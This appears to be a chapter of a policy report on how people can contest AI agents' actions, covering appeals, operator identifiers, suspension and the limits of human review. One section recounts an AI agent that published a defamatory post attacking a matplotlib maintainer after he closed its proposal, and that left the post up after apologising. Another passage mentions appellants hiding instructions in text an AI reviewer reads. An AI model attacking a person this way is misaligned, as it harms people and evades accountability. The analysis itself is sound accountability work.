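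### What people want when they contest a decision

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays. They asked the participants to imagine that a system designed for Amsterdam had flagged their home as a possible illegal holiday rental. After someone reported an address, the system would estimate the probability that the owner was breaking the rules. Amsterdam had not put the system into use.

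The participants wanted three things:

- help in making sense of the decision, including conversations with officials and outside advisers;
- support in contesting it, both from the city and from other people in the same position;
- a clear account of who was responsible for what.

The participants also wanted information that would help them fix the situation. A model-generated letter would meet few of these needs, however good its explanation, because they wanted to talk to a person.

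The study was small, the accusation was hypothetical and the decision-maker was a city. People may want much less from a shop that refused a $30 refund. But they probably also want to know who is responsible when they deal with a private company, where this can be harder to find out.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026, an AI agent using the account crabby-rathbun proposed a small improvement to the library's code, and Shambaugh closed the proposal (Willison, 2026). The project requires human involvement in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run agents on their own machines, responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice.

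Shambaugh had notice, because the agent posted a link to the article in the project's discussion. He also had an explanation of sorts, since the agent had set out its complaint at length, but he did not have the name of anyone responsible.

| Whom he could notify | What they could do | The obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Apologise and take the post down | It apologised but left the post up |
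| GitHub, the site hosting its account | Suspend the account | This would not reach the person running the agent, and deleting the account would remove evidence |
| The companies providing its models | Cut off access | He did not know which they were, and the agent used several |
| OpenClaw's developers | Change the software | The agent ran on a copy they did not control |
| The person running it | Stop the agent and correct the post | Nobody knew who this was |

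He could also have reported the case to a body that collects such incidents, such as the AI Incident Database. The database holds several reports on the attack, including *Report 6894* (2026), but it cannot order a correction. A lawsuit against an unknown defendant might have forced GitHub to reveal what it knew, but few volunteers could afford one.

The agent's operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" and had switched between several providers' models, so no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but kept the agent running for six days afterwards. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account had gone inactive by the time he wrote about this.

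Nobody has verified the operator's story. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The right person to notify would have been the same in each case. The agent did not help find that person. In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, it wrote that "MJ (crabby-rathbun)" had deployed it, but that was its own account.

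A second incident that week shows how much identification matters. Software again produced false material about Shambaugh, but this time there was a publisher he could hold to account. The news site Ars Technica had covered the story with quotations he never said or wrote. After he publicly asked for a correction, the site withdrew the article and admitted that it had used AI to fabricate the quotes, and the reporter apologised.

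It also matters how quickly the person is told. *The AI agent that bit back*, an analysis by the Berlin research institute HIIG, notes that search engines indexed the agent's post and journalists picked it up, leaving traces that are hard to remove. Even if the operator had deleted the post a week later, many people would already have read it.

### Agent identifiers and privacy

Shambaugh wants rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and would require platforms to enforce them. One way to make agents traceable is to give each one an agent identifier, a code attached to its actions that links them to whoever runs it.

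The simplest version is a public register where anyone could look up the operator's name. This is reasonable for a company that runs agents as part of its business, because it has little legitimate interest in hiding from the people its agents affect. An individual may have better reasons to stay anonymous, such as using an agent to publish criticism of an employer or hiding from a violent former partner. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them, to avoid starting a witch hunt.

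An identifier can also expose people who have done nothing wrong. If a personal assistant showed the same code to a pharmacy, an airline and a political party, those organizations could combine their records to build a profile of the assistant's owner. Using a different code with each service would prevent the simplest form of this tracking.

When the operator is an individual, a better design would have the platform keep their identity private and forward complaints to them. The platform would disclose the name only if a court or regulator ordered it to, much as the Court of Justice handles trade secrets. The operator could then answer a complaint anonymously, and nobody could unmask a critic merely by alleging harm. Operators can also prove that they control an agent without giving their names. Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to run this agent to send him a unique key and then post the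 same key from one of its accounts.

This design also has drawbacks. A store of operators' names would attract hackers and governments. A malicious operator could give false details or pass the agent off as a person, so the burden would fall mostly on honest users. Platforms could reduce evasion by verifying everyone's identity, but tracing the occasional abusive blog post does not justify ending anonymity for people who do not use agents at all.

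Most disputes with companies don't require a new identifier. In the passenger's case, the airline already knows whose credentials were used to cancel the booking and only has to tell her.

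## How an appeal against an agent's action can work

An appeal is a request to reconsider an agent's action or decision, made to someone with the authority to change it. The company must then decide the appeal and tell the person who made it the result. For example, if a start-up's agent cancels a passenger's booking, she is appealing if she writes that she never authorised the cancellation and wants her seat back.

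Companies often offer less than this. A company can close a complaint with an apology. Correcting data changes the record but not what the agent did because of it. If the start-up deletes the passenger's booking from its client's file, she still has no seat. Having the agent retry the task helps if a search has failed, but Shi and DiFranzo warn that once an agent has sent an email or cancelled a booking, repeating the task may make the problem worse. An agent that retries the passenger's case with the same wrong record might cancel her return flight too.

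### Who may appeal, and on what grounds

The right to appeal should not depend on having an account, since the passenger has none. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, lets people challenge a platform's refusal to remove someone else's post as well as the removal of their own. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that settles such disputes out of court. In the year to March 2026, 39% of its eligible disputes came from people and organisations who wanted a platform to take down content that broke its rules, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

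Four grounds would cover most appeals against agents:

- Nobody with authority over the booking, account or file approved the action.
- The agent relied on a wrong fact.
- The action broke the law or the company's own rules.
- The rule produced a result in this case that it was not meant to produce.

The last ground matters because reviewers often ask only whether the company followed its own rules. Appeals Centre Europe checks a platform's decision against the platform's own policies, with reference to human rights. If a company's policy is bad, a reviewer who can only apply it will keep upholding bad outcomes.

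The form should require only enough evidence to meet the triggering standard that Huang and Grote describe. The passenger would submit her ticket and a statement that she did not cancel.

### Deadlines and suspension

Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about content that a platform removed in the last six months. For an agent's action, it would be fairer to count the deadline from the day the person appealing learned of the action, because they may hear of it long afterwards. There also has to be a final cut-off.

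The company also needs a deadline for answering appeals. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to issue a decision, which is tolerable when the dispute is about a deleted photograph but too slow when it is about a flight next week. The company could promise an answer within hours if the harm can still be prevented, and within weeks if only money is at stake.

Suspension pending appeal means the action does not take full effect until the reviewer decides. If the agent has not acted yet, the company can hold the action. If the agent has closed a courier's account, the company can temporarily reopen it. But if an airline has resold a passenger's seat, the company can only keep the agent away from her other bookings and preserve the evidence.

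Suspension is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × K

where p is the probability that the appeal will succeed, H is the harm that waiting does to someone who is in the right, and K is the loss from suspending the action if the appeal fails. Suppose 30% of couriers who appeal an account closure win, and a courier loses $1,500 during a two-week review. If reopening the account of someone who deserved the closure costs $400 on average, the comparison is $450 against $280, and the company should reopen accounts during the review. If it suspects the couriers of stealing parcels and expects to lose $2,000, the comparison is $450 against $1,400, and it should keep them closed.

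A faster review can make suspension unnecessary. If the company decides in two days, the courier loses only about $214, and keeping the account closed is the better choice even in the first case. A quick decision also gives people less reason to appeal just to gain time.

### Who decides, and what a win is worth

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes that a separate unit inside the company hear the appeal first, with the power to reverse the outcome or order compensation. When the appeal concerns an agent's action, the unit should also be able to correct the record and send a faulty rule to whoever can rewrite it.

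Many people will give up before they reach an outside body, so it helps if rejected appeals go to one automatically. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer when an insurer upholds its own refusal to cover treatment. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed in 2025. In two other insurance markets without automatic outside review, the figures were 47% and 43%. The health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers look harder at their refusals if they know an outsider will see them. This is a plausible explanation for the difference, but it isn't proven, because the markets also differ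 in other ways.

An outside body also needs a way to make companies comply. European dispute bodies cannot bind platforms, which only have to engage with them in good faith. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives compliance figures for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. Platforms handled content in line with its recommendations in 64.9% of cases overall, but the rate was close to 90% at TikTok and around 13% at Meta. Fewer than 7% of people with disputes against Meta's platforms got what they wanted. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and have an interest in showing that the system is valuable, which makes the low Meta figure more credible.

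### How private appeal systems perform

Platforms, health insurers and card companies already handle many private appeals. Users in Europe have appealed 165 million moderation decisions directly to platforms since the Digital Services Act took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The best figures on how many people appeal come from American health insurance, where insurers often require approval before treatment (prior authorization). KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers all such requests, and the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers those for admission to skilled nursing facilities.

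| System | Share who appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms' internal appeals in the EU, first two years | Unknown | 30% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, year to March 2026 | Unknown | 59% of the cases in which it saw the content |
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% of refusals | 80.7%, including partial successes |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% of refusals | 95% |

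The 59% figure leaves out most of Appeals Centre Europe's work. It made more than 10,200 decisions, and in 72% of them the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. The problem was worst for suspended accounts, where the centre could review the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. Platforms can ignore default decisions, and many users have written to the centre in frustration. The campaign group HateAid (2025) tested platforms' reporting, complaint and dispute routes between April 2024 and July 2025 and also found serious deficiencies.

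Card payment disputes work better when a company doesn't respond. In a chargeback, the customer's bank takes a disputed payback back from the merchant, and if the merchant sends no evidence in time, the customer normally keeps the money. American law also lets credit-card customers withhold a disputed amount while the card issuer investigates, which is a form of suspension. The success rate of chargebacks is a weak guide to who was right, because most published figures come from firms that sell dispute services to merchants, and merchants complain that some customers dispute purchases they really made.

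Chargebacks work because a third party controls the money. An airline that lets outside agents change bookings could copy this by requiring a deposit from each company that runs those agents. If a company ignored a passenger's appeal, the airline could pay her from the deposit.

Many disputes also end before anyone rules on them. User Rights first sends the person's account to the platform, which can reverse its decision. Eder and colleagues report that this step settled 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, though the share was around 2% at one platform and more than half at another.

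### What a high reversal rate hides

People choose whether to appeal, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to do it, so the Medicare figures don't show that insurers get four out of five refusals wrong. Suppose two shops use agents to handle refunds, and each agent refuses 10,000 requests.

| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that customers appeal | 500 | 500 |
| Appeals that succeed | 400 | 400 |
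| Wrong refusals that nobody appeals | 100 | 3,000 |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 80% |
| True error rate | 5% | 34% |

The shops would publish the same reversal rate, although Shop B makes almost seven times as many mistakes. In general,

e = a × r + (1 − a) × u

where e is the overall error rate, a is the share of refusals that people appeal, r is the share of appeals that succeed, and u is the error rate among refusals that nobody appeals. An appeal system measures a and r but not u. With the Medicare figures for 2024, a × r is 9.3%. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the overall error rate could therefore be anywhere from 9.3%, if all the other refusals were right, to 97.8%, if all of them were wrong. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because some insurers reverse a refusal only after the doctor sends a missing document.

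A random audit also measures errors that no one appeals. If each shop paid a reviewer $15 a case to check 400 randomly chosen refusals, each audit would cost $6,000. Shop A would probably find an error rate between 3% and 7%, and Shop B between 29% and 39%.

For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the US health department's Office of Inspector General reviewed a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. It estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved. An earlier report had found that insurers reversed about 75% of the refusals that people appealed in 2014–2016. The years differ, and the earlier figure includes refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, but 75% would have been a very poor estimate of the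 error rate among all refusals.

The audit also showed how many mistakes appeals leave uncorrected. Insurers refused 1.5 million requests in 2018. If 13% of those refusals were wrong, insurers made about 195,000 mistakes, more than twice the 86,193 refusals they reversed on appeal that year. The reviewers also found that some refusals were wrong because insurers had applied clinical criteria that were not in Medicare's rules, and others because insurers had asked for documents when the file already contained enough.

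Reversal rates can still help a company decide what to audit. The inspector general's later work found that insurers reversed 95% of appealed refusals for skilled nursing facilities, while ASHE, an association for health-care engineers, reports 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. A company that saw such a gap between two of its agents should audit the one with the higher rate first. An audit should also include actions that affected strangers, even if nobody has challenged those actions.

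### Why people don't appeal, and what they think is fair

Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes research with marginalised people in the United States and India about applying for public services and appealing refusals. People needed an explanation of the refusal to appeal it, but that was not enough, because some were afraid to challenge the decision and others lacked the legal knowledge. A company can lower these barriers with a short form and a promise not to retaliate, though a courier who depends on a platform for work may not believe the promise.

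*Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) reviews earlier research in which people considered an appeal less fair if the original decision-maker heard it. It also cites an experiment in which participants divided things among a group with an algorithm's help. They considered the outcome fairer if they could correct or appeal it.

In a later experiment, 267 people judged loan decisions. The chance to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel that the lender had informed them fairly. There was no evidence that human oversight made a difference. In another online study, however, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred a human reviewer, because they thought they could influence a person more easily than an algorithm.

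The two results are consistent if people care more about having a human who will listen to them than about having a human somewhere in the process. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied how the make-up of the decision-maker affects people's views of fairness, including whether they see the decision-maker as able, well-meaning and honest. A company could therefore let people explain their case to the reviewer and ask questions. But these experiments measure perceived fairness, not accuracy.

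### Forty-three contested AI systems

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* examines what happens when people challenge AI systems outside an orderly appeal process. Its researchers collected 87 candidate cases from the AI Incident Database, earlier studies and the news, and kept 43 in which identifiable people made specific demands of identifiable companies or authorities. One researcher coded all the cases, and two others each checked half. They disagreed with the first on 12 cases, mostly because they had found further evidence, and settled these together.

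Organisations usually resisted. Some denied responsibility. The software company Workday, for example, argued that employers, not its screening tool, made the hiring decisions, but a court rejected that argument. Others played down the harm, tried to restrict who could challenge them, defended the system as better than human judgment, kept evidence secret, or made small concessions and delayed the rest.

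The study sorts the outcomes into four levels:

| Level | What changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | The person got a remedy | Arkansas restored benefits to people whose home care its formula had cut |
| System | The organisation repaired or withdrew the system | The UK dropped the algorithm it had used to set A-level grades in 2020 |
| Structural | A law or wider practice changed | Character.AI restricted minors' use of its chatbots |
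| Minimal or unresolved | Little or nothing | Clearview AI largely avoided paying European privacy fines |

Correcting an individual case often did not lead to wider repairs. Arkansas gave people back pay but resisted auditing its system. People who won could also wait years for the result. In Idaho, disabled people forced the state to agree in 2017 to replace the formula behind their care budgets, but the state had still not finished in 2026. An appeal system for agents should therefore keep a case open until the company has carried out the decision, and record separately whether the company has fixed the cause.

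Four disputes ended within a year, including the one over A-level grades. In each, the harm was obvious, people could tell who had caused it, and the organisation had a cheap alternative. Many disputes over agents could meet these conditions, since restoring a booking costs little if someone asks early enough. However, the researchers chose cases that had attracted public attention, so the study cannot show how often challenges succeed. It also provides little evidence about people who give up after one email.

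### Whether another AI may decide a first appeal

Human reviewers are slow and too expensive for many small disputes, so without an AI reviewer, a person disputing a $30 refund would often have no realistic way to appeal. An AI reviewer could answer within minutes, at any hour and in the person's own language, and apply the same standard throughout the day.

The main objection to using an AI reviewer is that it may share the first agent's errors. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 1,000 refunds and all the customers appeal. A reviewer that independently catches 90% of mistakes would correct 900. But suppose 600 of the refusals come from misreading the refund policy, and the reviewer runs on the same model and misreads it the same way, so it catches only 10% of them. It would correct 60 of those and 360 of the other 400, for a total of 420. The remaining 580 customers would each have two matching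 refusals, which would look like strong evidence against them even though 540 of them were refused twice because of the same misreading.

Using a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two models from different developers can still fail together if they read the same wrong file or the same badly written policy. An AI reviewer should therefore decide first appeals only under these conditions:

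1. It gets its evidence from the outside system, such as the airline's booking record, and does not rely on the first agent's summary.
2. The company tests it on known errors by the first agent and measures how often it misses them.
3. It can grant an appeal by itself, but a person must confirm any rejection that the customer disputes.
4. People randomly audit its decisions, including rejections that the customer accepted.
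5. It does not decide cases in which a mistake would do severe harm that nobody can reverse.

The third condition is the most important, and it resembles the automatic outside review in Medicare Advantage. The company can save money on easy cases, but software never makes the final decision against anyone. The person who confirms a rejection has to review the case first. Some laws already require human intervention on request.

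People will try to trick an AI reviewer that can grant appeals but not reject them. The appellant writes the text that the model reads and could hide instructions in it. A company can limit the damage by capping the amount that the AI may award and checking a sample of its awards. Some people will also dislike having an AI review their appeal, even if it is accurate, and they should be able to ask for a person at the start without giving a reason.

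### Floods of machine-written appeals

AI also makes it easier to file appeals. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that government agencies offer AI tools that explain a decision, tell claimants what further evidence would help and guide them through an appeal. This would help people who cannot afford a lawyer. But the extra appeals could overwhelm reviewers, especially if personal AI assistants appeal every refusal by default.

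People appealed about 470,000 of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024. If software had appealed all of them, insurers would have had almost nine times as many cases. Some of that increase would be welcome, because the inspector general's audit suggests that many people with good cases never appeal. A company should therefore not reject an appeal because a machine wrote it, since the problem it describes, such as a cancelled booking, may still be real.

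It makes more sense to limit repeat appeals. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, received 8,288 user appeals over six months in 2025, and 10% were duplicates. If every appeal includes the reference number of one action, a company can merge duplicates automatically. It can also refuse a second appeal that contains no new evidence, and ask for proof that the person appealing had a booking or an account.

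Appeals that raise the same question can go to a reviewer together. If 4,000 customers say that an agent misread the refund policy, one person can decide what the policy means, and the company can apply the answer to all 4,000 and to customers who never appealed. This would have helped the victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme.

Fees are a cruder solution. A $10 fee would stop most automated appeals, but also many honest appeals in $30 disputes. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms pay for out-of-court disputes, which gives them a reason to make fewer mistakes. A small company could not survive paying for 50,000 baseless appeals, so it should be able to recover the cost from people who file them in bad faith.

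Floods of appeals also make deadlines harder to set. If an appeal succeeds automatically when the company misses its deadline, people have a reason to flood the company with appeals, but if it fails automatically, the company has a reason to employ too few reviewers. One compromise is to let small claims succeed by default and send larger ones to the outside body at the company's expense. The company could get extra time if it can show that an unusual surge caused the delay.

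## When human review changes the outcome

In human review, a person with authority to change an outcome reconsiders it after the agent has acted, whereas approval comes beforehand. Suppose the passenger whose booking the start-up's agent cancelled files an appeal. A careful reviewer might check the airline's records, see that she never authorised the change, and try to restore her seat, but a hurried one might reject the appeal because the agent's note about a duplicate booking seems plausible. The start-up could call both human review, so a law that requires review also has to specify what the reviewer must do.

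### Colorado's definition of meaningful review

In SB 26-189, the Colorado General Assembly defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone the company designates, who:

1. has authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
2. considers the relevant primary evidence that is available;
3. has training in how to conduct the review;
4. does not default to the system's output;
5. has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

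The company does not have to give the reviewer source code, model weights or other trade secrets. The act does not define primary evidence, but the term most naturally means material that exists independently of the system's output, such as an applicant's résumé or the airline's booking record.

The definition doesn't require the reviewer to be independent or to have enough time. A company could assign the review to the employee who originally accepted the software's recommendation and give her two minutes to reconsider it.

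In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights says the "mere presence" of a human is not enough. It says the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's report makes recommendations to the government and does not change the law.

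Even a good definition may require more than people can do. In 2022, Ben Green published a critique of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. As Crick summarises it, Green argues that the policies often give people tasks that the evidence suggests they cannot perform reliably. The policies may also make flawed systems look safe. If Green is right, requiring human review can do harm by making it easier for an organisation to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected.

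### Why access to the evidence is not enough

Green's argument depends largely on automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A reviewer makes an error of commission if she upholds a wrong refusal because the software recommended it. She makes an error of omission if she restores a passenger's outbound flight but overlooks the return flight, which the agent also cancelled but did not flag.

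The effect can be large even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

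These radiologists had the authority to reject the suggestion, the relevant training and the primary evidence in front of them. Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced group got most of the misleading cases wrong.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in hiring. In the study, 528 people completed 1,526 screening exercises for 16 occupations, with recommendations that simulated a language model's. They had four minutes for each exercise to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference. Even participants who thought the recommendations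 were poor or unimportant sometimes followed them.

The main candidates were about equally qualified, so their résumés gave participants little reason to reject a recommendation. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can sway close decisions, but not that people would pass over a clearly better candidate. It still casts doubt on the US personnel office's assumption that an official's independent review will correct a hiring tool's mistakes. A reviewer who looks at one rejected applicant at a time may find every decision defensible and not notice that the tool favours one race.

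None of these experiments tested appeals. Participants made a first decision with a machine's advice, and nobody argued against that advice. An appeal reviewer also hears from the person contesting the decision, which may make the reviewer more sceptical of the agent.

### Why a warning about the system is not enough

Colorado expects a reviewer to understand the system's limitations. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether this kind of knowledge helps. The researchers recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants.

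About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used an AI that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but they were no less likely to follow its recommendations than people using the fair AI were.

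Participants who decided alone favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the discriminatory AI turned it into a preference for men. Participants with the discriminatory AI also favoured Germans over Italians.

The participants had a reason to ignore the warning, though. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants performed, and the discriminatory AI predicted performance with about 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for the fair one. An employee with a target to meet faces a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so employees with formal authority to override a system may not use it if doing so looks disloyal.

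Gaudeul and colleagues found that even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better overall grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. People followed the discriminatory AI more often when its preferences matched their own, and overrode the fair AI to choose the kind of applicant they preferred.

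Explaining the output may not solve this either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

Courts have also had to decide whether a company's human review is real. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed. Uber said people on its Risk team in Kraków manually investigated each case after a signal of possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the company did not show that this review was much more than a "purely symbolic act".

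The court had no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) also reports that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence.

The drivers wanted information about the decisions to close their accounts. The court ordered Uber to provide the personal data behind the closures so that drivers could check whether it was accurate and lawfully used, but did not order the company to reopen the accounts. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's analysis, reports that three of the four drivers won. For the fourth, the court found too little to show that Uber had wrongly refused the request. In October 2023, a further ruling found that Uber had failed to comply.

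The same court also ruled against the ride-hailing company Ola in April 2023. WageIndicator reports that the court again required meaningful rather than token oversight, and ordered Ola to give drivers the information they had requested. It had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it.

These rulings give companies a reason to document their reviews. An action record could show which evidence the reviewer opened, what the affected person said and whether the outcome changed. Such records would have helped Uber if its team had really investigated. They can't prove that a review was thorough, because a reviewer can open a file without reading it.

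### How many errors remain after review

The value of review depends on how many mistakes reach a reviewer and how many of those the reviewer catches. Let N be the number of outcomes, e the share that are wrong, s the share of wrong outcomes that someone reviews, and c the share of reviewed errors that the reviewer corrects. The number of errors left is

N × e × (1 − s × c)

Suppose an agent refuses 10,000 refunds, and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong.

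| Wrong refusals reviewed | Reviewed errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 955 |
| 10% | 90% | 910 |
| 50% | 90% | 550 |
| 100% | 45% | 550 |

If only a tenth of the mistakes reach an excellent reviewer, more than 900 customers still go without their money. That is likely if review depends entirely on appeals and few people appeal. Reviewing every decision catches no more mistakes than reviewing half as many mistakes would if the extra work halves the share that reviewers catch. A 45% catch rate is not unusually low, since the very experienced radiologists caught about the same share.

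### When reviewers overturn correct outcomes

The formula assumes that reviewers never make things worse. Let w be the share of correct outcomes that a reviewer wrongly overturns. Review then reduces the total number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

or, equivalently, if e is greater than w ÷ (c + w).

The very experienced radiologists caught 45.5% of the wrong suggestions, but gave a wrong rating 17.7% of the time when the suggestion was right. At those rates, they would improve on the AI only if it was wrong more than 28% of the time. The rates would probably change with a more reliable AI, because people might trust it more, so 28% is an illustration and not a general threshold.

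In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in an experiment with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Participants classified recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. When the AI was right 90% of the time, the participants using it were right only 81% of the time. They must have rejected at least 9.5% of its correct answers, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes.

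The researchers then made the AI less accurate without telling the physicians. In the last of four blocks, every AI answer was wrong, and the physicians classified 58% of the recordings correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Only 12.5% of them reported noticing the decline without being asked about it directly. The researchers also mismatched the sound and picture in that block, so the AI's errors may not be the only reason for the result.

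Experts also don't always make better diagnoses with help from an AI that catches what they miss. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested five cardiologists on 200 heart scans. The AI identified all 100 cases of severe aortic stenosis, a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. Seeing its results did not improve the cardiologists' diagnosis rates, but it did improve their referrals for further investigation and their agreement with each other.

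Trials of physicians using language models have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In their next trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but that adding a physician did not automatically produce better results than the AI alone.

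The more accurate an agent is, the fewer correct outcomes a reviewer can wrongly overturn before review does more harm than good. If an agent is wrong in 2% of cases and a reviewer catches 60% of its mistakes, review reduces errors only if she wrongly overturns less than about 1.2% of the agent's correct outcomes. This is a strong argument against having people redo everything an accurate agent does.

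It is a weaker argument against appeals, because people with good cases are probably more likely to appeal. Suppose a company sends 1,000 outcomes to reviewers who perform like the very experienced radiologists. If 10% of the outcomes are wrong, the reviewers will correct about 46 of them and make about 159 correct outcomes wrong. If the company instead sends 1,000 appealed outcomes, 40% of which are wrong, the reviewers will correct 182 and make 106 correct outcomes wrong.

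The two kinds of mistake may also differ in how much harm they do. A shop that grants a $30 refund it did not owe loses $30, while a passenger whose valid appeal fails may miss a funeral. A company can reasonably accept some wrong reversals to avoid worse mistakes. It should be more careful when a reversal takes something from another person, for example if restoring one passenger's seat means removing the passenger who bought it afterwards.

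### Five remedies for weak review

| Remedy | What it changes | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | The reviewer checks outside records before reading the agent's summary | Probably useful when checking is easy, but these studies did not test it on agents |
| Judgment first | The reviewer records a view before seeing the agent's answer | Tested, with conflicting results |
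| Planted test cases | The company adds cases with known answers to the queue | Good for measuring reviewers, but not tested here as a way to improve them |
| Time allowances | The company limits how many cases each reviewer must finish | Findings on time pressure are mixed |
| Published overturn rates | Outsiders can see how often review changes the outcome | Not tested in these experiments |

Independent evidence should help more in many agent disputes than it did in the experiments. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A reviewer can check the name on a flight booking in a minute, without the years of training needed to read a mammogram. The review screen should therefore open with the airline's record, not the agent's account of what it did. A dispute over why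 an agent ranked one job applicant below another is closer to the hard cases in the experiments.

Earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer reduced over-reliance. But when Schlicker and colleagues had half of their physicians classify each recording first, those physicians did not perform better overall. In the block where the AI was always wrong, they finished with 52% correct, against 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. Each group had only 24 people, so the experiment does not settle the question.

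The physicians' initial judgments did not become less accurate as the AI deteriorated, but their confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI. The researchers suggest that telling physicians the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests may have led them to doubt themselves rather than the AI. Once the AI became unreliable, the physicians' unassisted judgments were better than their final ones. In an appeal, the company could go further and withhold the agent's reasoning from the reviewer until she has decided. If she disagreed with the agent, a second person could examine the disagreement so that she would not be pressured to change her mind.

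Planted cases would let a company estimate c and w directly. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The company should also plant correct outcomes, or reviewers could score well by overturning everything. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a more precise measure of automation bias, which counts how often a person starts with the right answer and abandons it after seeing the machine's wrong one. To use this measure, the company would have to record the person's judgment both before and after they see the machine's answer.

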